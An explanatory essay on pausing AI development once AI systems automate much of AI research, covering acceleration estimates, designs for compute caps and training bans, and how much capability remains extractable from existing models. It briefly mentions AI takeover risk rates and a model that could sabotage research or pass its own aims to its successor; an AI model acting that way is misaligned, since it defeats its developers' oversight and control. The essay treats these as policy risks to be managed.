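# Pausing AI development after research automation has begun

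## What research automation is and what a pause can mean

A pause on AI development is a temporary halt to developing more capable AI systems. Supporters hope to use the time to make AI safer and to let laws and institutions catch up. Some proposals would delay the halt, or a milder limit on speed, and tie it to research automation, meaning AI systems doing a substantial share of the work of designing, coding and testing new AI systems. In July 2026, according to the US think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

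By then, at least one of those companies had already begun automating research. A late pause is a halt to capability development that starts after research automation has begun. If the plan was to stop when AI began to do AI research, what can still be gained by stopping now that it has?

### The research loop

Developers improve AI models by repeating a cycle. Someone proposes a change, such as to the network's design or the data it learns from. Someone writes the code and tests the change in a small experiment, usually on a model far smaller than the one customers will get. Changes that help go into a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. Developers then evaluate the finished model by testing what it can do and how it behaves. The team starts on the next model using the finished one and the lessons from building it.

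Nearly all of this uses compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train, test and run AI systems. Running a trained model to do work is called inference. A chatbot answering a customer's question is inference, and so is an AI agent debugging training code overnight for an engineer. The same model on the same chips can serve the public or help build its own successor.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that coding is the part of AI development that its Claude models have automated most. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates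 the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported about four times the output they would have had without AI, which the company suspects is also somewhat high.

Claude also runs experiments well once somebody has set the goal. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness tests. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so this result doesn't imply that real training runs would go 52 times faster, but the comparison with the human and with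 the older model is fair.

In a more open-ended trial, Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

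Humans still mostly choose what to work on. Researchers call the skill of choosing well research taste, and Anthropic tried to measure a small part of it. It collected 129 cases where one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whose next step was better. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's step 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The models seem useful for a second opinion but some way from being able to direct research.

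### Why a better model speeds up the search for the next one

Models grow more capable partly because developers use more compute and partly because of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less compute or more capability for the same compute. Developers find these methods by repeatedly writing code and running experiments. A model that does this work faster helps developers find the next method sooner, and the model built with that method is even better at the work.

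Faster research speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. Cotra treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose compute keeps growing as before. If better methods supplied half of past growth, they must improve three times as fast for the total to double, and if they supplied two thirds, two and a half times as fast is enough (for a share *s*, the factor is 1 + 1/*s*). Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

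Better methods depend on compute as well as researchers' labour, because every idea needs testing. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, which makes the pace of discovery grow with the square root of labour. Doubling that pace then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the boost needed by late 2026 is around tenfold, and Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold. The agreement is suggestive, but both numbers are rough, and Cotra acknowledges that the true one could be much higher or lower.

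Slow steps can also limit the speed of the whole loop, a principle engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI makes nine tenths of a project instantaneous but people take as long as before over the last tenth, the project goes at most ten times as fast. Anthropic has already met one such limit, since Claude produces code faster than people can review it. It is unclear whether such limits will stop the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for them inside Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

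### Partial and full automation

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has named two later milestones. The Automated Coder is the point at which AI fully automates software engineering. Top-expert-dominating AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including research taste. The takeoff period is the time between the two. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses a year and a half as a worked example of how long this period would last if nobody slows down, but the group says it is highly uncertain about the length.

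At the Automated Coder milestone, people may still decide which experiments are worth running. Anthropic thinks the AI industry is probably heading for a world like that, where most of the work is automated and humans set directions and judge results. Under full automation, AI systems would design and build their successors by themselves, which the field calls recursive self-improvement. IFP cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put full automation at 2028 or earlier. In a simple forecasting model from METR, AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

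Partial automation of AI research could also be harmful, because research might speed up a great deal before machines do all of it. METR (2026) objected in May that an earlier risk report by Anthropic had overlooked this possibility. IFP points out that even full automation might only keep the present trend going if useful data ran short, or if gains on problems with checkable answers failed to carry over to messier ones.

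AI doesn't start doing AI research on a single day, so a plan to pause at that point needs to name a more exact one. The AI Futures Project, for instance, models limits on compute that begin at the Automated Coder milestone. Judging by the June 2026 figures, those limits would begin well after AI had taken over most of the coding.

### The pace of progress in late 2026

The best outside evidence on how far research automation has progressed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

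The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores are rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

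The estimate drops to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models, which would change Cotra's calculation a lot. If methods supplied half of past growth, they would have to improve 1.8 times as fast to produce an overall factor of 1.4. The labour behind them would have to grow a little more than threefold, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. According to IFP, Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, had seen no recent speed-up in its own benchmarking as of August 2026.

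Part of the disagreement may come from which models people count. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the data from released models alone. That explanation is hard to defend once unreleased models are included. METR had data on the unreleased models and Epoch did not, which is a good reason to lean towards METR's figure. However, that figure covers only tasks with clear answers at one company, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind it.

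Anthropic reached a similar conclusion using a different test, the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy. On 10 November 2026, it stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that there are two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think it is close to having. The other is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must be likely if the trend continues.

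Anthropic based its finding on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged, with some uncertainty, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because theSafety document concerned a single model and the finding concerned the direction of the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had gone further, calling it plausible that the company's models had met the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned against that view.

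Meeting the threshold did not stop development. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans mainly to monitor development more closely at this stage by keeping records of critical work, using AI systems to search those records for security threats and for misconduct by people or machines, and testing its models' alignment more systematically. Alignment means that the models pursue the aims their developers intend.

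### Who pauses, and when

Anthropic acknowledges that a single company can stop whenever it likes, but expects this to do little beyond changing who is in front. A government can do more because it can bind every developer on its territory at once. The AI Futures Project believes the United States could impose a pause immediately and with almost no preparation, for example by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. It argues that this would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. They could still do their own research.

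Only an agreement between countries deals with that, and it is the hardest kind of pause to arrange. Each side has to be able to check that the others have stopped, which is difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The parties also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but notes that the verification systems for earlier arms treaties took decades to build.

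People in this debate often use the broader term "pacing" for anything that slows or redirects AI development. A pause is the strictest form of pacing. IFP proposes moving people and compute away from the riskiest kinds of automated research and into safety work or wider use of existing models. It accepts that, even then, capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

Comparing a halt now with a halt later requires a measure of danger over time. This is usually the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. At a hazard of 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through a year safely is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.89, which leaves a risk of about 11 percent. In the AI Futures Project's example, a regulator might allow each of three companies an average risk of 1 percent a month of an irreversible AI takeover. For development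 at full speed, the group supposes a 75 percent risk over the whole takeoff period, which would be more than 7 percent a month if spread evenly. It expects the early months to be safer than the late ones.

If that is right, there is a case for pausing later. An early pause, before research automation, gives people more time while the hazard is still low and they do nearly all the research. In a late pause, developers already have models that can do much of it. They could use those models for safety research, which is why the AI Futures Project considers time late in the takeoff period more valuable than time at the start. The models could also keep finding better methods for developing AI, wherever the terms of the pause allow it.

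## What a halt stops and what it leaves running

How much of the research loop a halt interrupts depends on its terms. A government can restrict training runs, the use of a company's chips, the models used in research, or the purpose of the research. Developers could get around each restriction in a different way, and some of the work would continue legally.

### Stopping training and research compute

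The simplest design is a ban on frontier training, meaning any training run above a set amount of compute. Nobody can build the next large model while the ban lasts, but researchers can still develop ideas, AI agents can still write code, and both can test changes on small models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments. The ban would have left that 90 percent free, except for any experiments above the threshold.

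A fixed compute threshold also gets weaker over time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 27 units of compute to train today would take 9 in a year and 1 in three years. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold without knowing how good the companies' unpublished methods had become.

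Requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers closes most of these gaps. Experiments stop along with training, the companies' own AI agents have no chips to run on, and any capacity that customers don't want sits idle. The AI Futures Project sees two main ways companies could still make progress. They could generate training data in advance, and their engineers could keep making inference more efficient.

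A company that expected a halt could run its best model at full capacity beforehand to produce worked solutions to train on afterwards. This would matter a lot if most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, which is one argument that Cunningham and colleagues list. More efficient inference lets the same chips serve more customers during the halt and run more AI researchers after it. Some of these gains are limited, since code that already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency can get at most twice as fast.

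A company could also get around the rule through its customers. An outside firm could use the model to produce training data and sell it back, or the company could train on its own records of what customers did with the model. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither, with auditors inside the companies and protection for whistleblowers. Customers could still use the model for AI research on their own chips, unless the rule also covered customers.

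A pause that gives all of a developer's compute to customers also stops any safety research that needs chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of ways to pace AI, therefore includes a second kind of pause that moves compute from capability research to safety research. In Gan's scenario, a developer normally uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and the rest for customers, so this pause would raise the safety share to 55 percent. The regulator would then have to tell safety research from capability research, which is hard because a lot of work is both.

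To avoid that problem, the AI Futures Project proposes that at least 70 percent of compute go to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research whose code and results the company publishes. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor. The group would start the safety share at about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the arrangement worked. Auditors could let companies withhold some code, such as any that reveals a model's architecture. But a company that has to publish may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the results less useful for its real models.

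Even honest safety work can advance capabilities. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better worker. The AI Futures Project assumes that such side effects are worth as much as another 5 percent of compute. Added to the 5 percent that companies may use freely, this gives capability research the equivalent of 10 percent. The usual amount is 50 percent in Gan's scenario, so capability research would get a fifth of that, or a tenth if safety work has no side effects. The minimum shares would therefore slow capability research, but a company could still train stronger models under them.

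### Restricting which models do research

The AI Futures Project also suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do AI research. Training, experiments and human research could continue at full compute. Because a new model couldn't help build its immediate successor, the rule would weaken the feedback, but it wouldn't stop it.

The AI Futures Project expects progress under this rule to be faster at low capability levels than under the minimum shares, and slower at high ones. Relying on an old model slows research more when new models are improving quickly. That could make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI research will accelerate much, since it would slow progress little if they were right. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass its own aims on to its successor.

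Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Exceptions for safety work and monitoring would be valuable, but companies could abuse them. The rule also works badly alongside a ban on training, because after nine months without a new model, every existing one is old enough to use for AI research.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a shorter delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. They could presumably keep using older models for research in the meantime, so they would lose only the extra speed of the new one. The delay would give testers time with the new model before its successor depended on its work. But the wait applies only to "much stronger" models, so a developer that made a series of small improvements might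 never trigger it.

A ban on self-improvement alone would be narrower. Companies could keep training models for biology, mathematics or materials science, but not for AI research or chip design. The reasoning is that models become good at whatever their training data and exercises cover, so a model trained for biology is unlikely to turn into a good AI researcher. Companies would also still have a profitable business, which would give them less reason to cheat. But somebody would have to check what goes into every large training run, and companies could argue that practice on machine-learning problems helps a model with biology.

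This ban is also weaker if it comes after models can already do much of AI research, because a ban on training new models would still allow people to use the existing ones for that research. The ban would have to cover their use as well, and auditors would again have to judge which tasks count as AI research.

### Whether better software can sustain its own progress

Several of these designs limit computing power but leave people and models free to look for better methods. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that progress might keep accelerating even if the number of chips never grew.

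The argument starts from an AI system that can do all the work of AI researchers. Better methods then let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, but the easy ideas run out. If doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency, the next doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows.

Eth and Davidson estimated this return by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Software had probably improved faster, which in their model means progress would accelerate. They think AI could become dramatically more capable within months on fixed hardware. A fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments, and training a new model can take months, but they expect better methods to speed up both experiments and training.

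Cunningham and colleagues turn the argument into a condition that data can test. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than one:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of index points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7.

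Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. They estimate the last quantity at about 6.5. For the feedback to be strong enough, a model that scores one point higher must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 percent (1 ÷ 6.5). Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain while its models gained 16 points, but even that is only about 9 percent a point. On these numbers the feedback is not yet strong enough, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

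The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is growing. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort has only tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent a point. The reported 9 percent would then be enough, but outsiders don't have the data to tell whether these figures are right.

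Even if the condition holds, it applies to a world where the amount of compute is fixed and companies are free to use it as they like. Giving all compute to customers would take away the chips that automated researchers run on. A ban on frontier training interrupts the feedback loop at another point, because most better methods make a model more capable only once someone trains a model with them. Eth and Davidson's argument is a much stronger objection to a freeze on new chips, or to a training threshold so high that companies can keep building better models beneath it.

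### How far progress depends on experiments

The usual reply to the software argument is that somebody has to test the ideas. If thinking can't replace experiments, a million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips will mostly be waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the rate at which methods improve as

θ × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

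Here *A* is the quality of existing methods, *K* is research compute, *L* is labour by people or AI, and θ is a constant. The function *F* combines compute and labour into research effort. The exponent φ describes how better methods affect the search for further ones, and if it is below 1, proportional gains get harder to find as methods improve. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for people each getting less done when they work in parallel.

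How easily labour can replace compute in *F* depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu show that this number changes what an explosion in software quality requires:

- If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for fixed compute, and an explosion needs φ + λ > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of compute in research.
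- If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, and an explosion needs φ > 1.

They think φ > 1 is implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and is based on how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The first result was 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily. Allowing for experiments having to grow along with the largest models lowered the estimate to −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. That would mean labour can't replace frontier-sized experiments at all. Better methods wouldn't help either, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion.

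The data are too weak to choose between the two. Based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. The estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments that year suggests a very different split, although the two sources may define the categories differently. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a mistake here could badly distort the second result.

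One study estimated that training methods for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, later took a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. They measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, made training only 7.9 times more efficient at that size.

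They then trained both designs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers, and a further 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between model size and training data. Together these make up 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain they could reconstruct.

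If most gains appear only at large scale, limiting compute slows progress. Developers can't get the full benefit of a good method, and they may not recognise it, because it looks ordinary in a small test. But this is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. The study also included no experiments on training data and doesn't cover reinforcement learning or anything since 2023.

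Barnett's results are less encouraging for anyone hoping to slow research by limiting chips. He listed 36 innovations used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the experiments in the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or under a cap of eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. A quarter needed almost no computation, though testing some of these still took many chips at once.

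Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale, so finding these methods took more compute than the totals show, though researchers under a cap would waste less. The compute behind new innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If hardware needs keep growing too, the median innovation will take around 1,000 H100s by 2028. Developers trained frontier models in 2025 on ten to a hundred times that much hardware, so a company left with a tenth of such a cluster could still run the median experiment, but it would have to run fewer at once.

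The transformer's history helps to reconcile the two studies. According to Barnett, its inventors used one machine with eight chips. Yet Gundlach and colleagues credit it with most of the efficiency gains of the following years, at scales its inventors never tried. During a halt, people could probably keep inventing new methods with little compute, but they would have to wait for large runs to find out which ones are worth having. They might then make a lot of progress quickly once training resumed.

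### Research on a tenth of the compute

Suppose the efficiency of AI methods doubles every *N* months at full research compute, and the speed of progress is proportional to compute raised to the power ε, which is another elasticity. With a fraction *c* of the compute, efficiency doubles every *N* ÷ *c*^ε months.

Gan sets ε at ½, the same square-root rule that Cotra applies to labour. A tenth of the compute then gives about 32% of the speed. If experiments are the only thing holding research back, ε could be as high as 1, in which case a tenth of the compute would give a tenth of the speed.

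| Yearly efficiency gain at full compute | Doubling time at full compute | At a tenth, ε = ½ | At a tenth, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 7.6 months | 24 months | 76 months |
| Tenfold | 3.6 months | 11 months | 36 months |

A cap on compute that sounds severe could still allow a good deal of progress. If efficiency was tripling each year before the cap, a year at a tenth of the compute would improve it by about 40 percent if ε is ½, and by 12 percent if ε is 1. If efficiency was growing tenfold each year, it would still double in a year under the lower elasticity.

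One reason to expect the higher elasticity once research automation is under way is that AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments. A cap on compute therefore reduces both, whereas with human researchers it only reduces the experiments they can run. If labour and experiments each have an elasticity of ½ and AI does all the work, cutting both to a tenth cuts progress to a tenth. Companies have been moving quickly towards automated research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

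The table also assumes that the models doing the research don't improve. In Gan's scenario, top-expert-dominating AI does research ten times as fast as the Automated Coder with the same compute. With ε at ½, that speedup would more than make up for losing nine tenths of the compute. Nobody would build such a model during a complete halt, but a company could eventually build one under minimum compute shares.

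### AI that needs fewer experiments

A company could also get around a cap by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave eight AI research problems to AI models and 24 human experts. Participants could only propose experiments and interpret the results, and the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours of computation on one H100.

For each problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computation the models needed to match the score of the best human attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

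On that trend, about ten months of better models would make up for a tenfold cut in experimental compute. This is a problem for minimum compute shares, because they let companies keep training. It matters much less for a full halt, because the gains came mainly from new models, which a halt would stop. Companies could still get more out of their existing models. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose about 1.4-fold, though the confidence interval includes the possibility of no improvement.

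The trend also gives a rough estimate of how much efficiency developers would lose under the waiting rules. A nine-month-old model would be about an eighth as efficient with experiments as the newest one. A wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce that efficiency by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Overall research would slow by less, since it also depends on things that TasteVal doesn't measure.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured time saved on one chip. A researcher who is twice as efficient gets the same result in half the time on the same hardware, but can't necessarily get it in the same time on half the hardware. A cap that removes nine tenths of a company's chips mainly reduces how many experiments it can run in parallel, so better choices may not fully make up for the lost chips.

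The problems were also unusually well defined, with quick and reliable scores. Hiding the scoring rule on four of them roughly halved two models' efficiency, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models' final scores, ignoring how much computation they used, have been doubling only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The submissions mostly tuned and combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either, but they had only 40 hours of computation.

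Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their trend to Cunningham and colleagues' condition, adding better choice of experiments as a second way for AI to speed up research. If AI does all the research, progress sustains itself across most of the plausible range of assumptions. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. They call these results naive extrapolations, which seems right given how different eight small problems are from a frontier company's research.

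Choosing the problem and the general approach is a separate skill. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models did about as well as the research communities at picking broad directions, but much worse at finding concrete approaches. For now, human researchers probably still supply many of the most important ideas, and they could keep coming up with them during any of these halts.

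## Capability still to be drawn from existing models

AI systems could become noticeably more capable during a halt on training, even if no company trained another frontier model. A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights, and a halt leaves that file and the software that runs it unchanged. People who use the model still benefit from the methods that went into building it, and they can keep finding ways to get better results from it.

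Getting more capability out of a trained model is called elicitation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates, for each technique, how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques improved the model as much as increasing its training compute more than fivefold would have, and any extra training they needed typically used less than 1 percent of the compute in the original run.

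### An unknown ceiling

Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance, argues that nobody knows how capable today's models could become. Scher asks whether a strong team, given four years and a tenth of the compute used for a model's main training run, could get today's best models to automate 95 percent of current AI research tasks. Scher expects most people who worry about AI risk to think this is impossible, but sees no way to prove them right.

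Existing models have untapped capability because companies replace their best models within months, so it makes little sense to spend years learning how to use one. Scher thinks the last models that researchers explored fully were from the time of BERT, a 2018 language model that thousands of people worked with for years. Chipmakers turned to processors with several cores only when their usual method of making a single core faster stopped working. A halt on training could similarly push AI developers towards methods they have neglected.

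Nobody can disprove the claim, but that is weak evidence for it. A better test is to look at what people have gained from fixed models so far and which of those gains level off.

### Better tools and agent set-ups

An agent set-up, also called a harness or scaffold, is the program that controls what text a model receives, runs the tools the model calls, and returns the results. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model able to carry out each step of a procedure may be unable to represent the whole procedure. The set-up makes up for this by calling the model repeatedly and tracking the state of the work.

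Improving the set-up around a model can produce large gains. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), an improved set-up raised models' average score across six test settings from 68.6 to 78.1 percent without changing their weights. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent rewrite the set-up around GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI. The model's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on LawBench, where the task was to predict the charges in legal cases. It beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was still using the original set-up, by 16 points.

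Kim and colleagues then gave each system 64 attempts per case and counted the cases it solved at least once. The new set-up's lead over the old one shrank to 3 points, and the larger model moved ahead by 4. Most of the improvement had come from making the small model reliable on cases it could already solve some of the time.

A better set-up can also let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, by finding information the model lacked. One test question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original set-up repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The new one searched for the name it had just found, and answered correctly 122 times. But on the hardest questions in that test, none of the 40 set-ups from one round of automated improvement did better than a larger model with the original set-up.

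Stronger models seem to gain less from a better set-up. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published results on software engineering problems. Depending on the set-up, the older GPT-4o solved between 23 and 39 percent, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73 and 78 percent. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found the same pattern in machine-learning engineering, which is closer to AI research. Elaborate search procedures helped weaker models, but stronger ones did as well or better without them, in a plain coding session. This may not hold for every kind of work. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of five models on GAIA, a test for general assistants, in which changing the set-up moved a model's score by up to 28 points.

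### Longer reasoning

Existing models can also do more when they are given more computation for each task. With a larger budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, a model can try more approaches and correct more of its mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports this effect on cybersecurity tasks, measuring a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that leading models could complete 80 percent of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

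Such gains require increasingly large token budgets. AISI found that each doubling of the budget on its cybersecurity tests added about the same number of percentage points, so going from 1 million tokens to 2 million helps about as much as going from 50 million to 100 million.

In some fields the gains have nearly run out. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models more tokens than testers usually allow:

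| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

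The software budgets were already large and grew by less than a factor of two, so those results don't rule out bigger gains at larger budgets. The mathematics figure is based on only 12 problems. The medical result is the clearest case of a plateau, since using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

How much a larger budget helps also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they weren't. An AI research agent usually needs chips to get that kind of feedback, because it has to run an experiment.

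*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found that, for models from every period studied, scores eventually levelled off as the models used more tokens. Newer models could generally use more tokens before levelling off, but a halt would prevent newer models from being built. Substituting longer reasoning for training also takes a lot of compute. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference to match the larger one, although the token counts in the example given (1.6 million against 111,000) differ by a factor of about 14.

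### Light further training

If the rules of a pause allow it, a developer can adjust a finished model's weights with a small amount of additional training. The most important recent use of such training is to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced the first of these in late 2024. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that, on three tests of mathematics and science, this approach improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

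Further training can also make the gains from longer reasoning permanent. A developer lets a model work on problems for a long time, keeps the best solutions, and trains a model of similar size to reach them more directly. The improved model can then produce better solutions for the next round. Ruiloba Portilla finds that this cycle has become much cheaper, but outsiders can't tell how far companies have taken it.

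A training ban therefore needs a separate limit for further training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt, has proposed a limit of 10²³ computing operations. For a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, this would still allow further training that uses 0.1 percent as much computation as the original run. That is enough for several of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed, some of which needed less than 0.01 percent.

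AI agents can themselves try to draw more capability from existing models. In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours on a single H100 chip to improve a model through further training. joelbkr reports in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that several recent agents stopped after two to four hours on average, so their scores probably understate what they could do.

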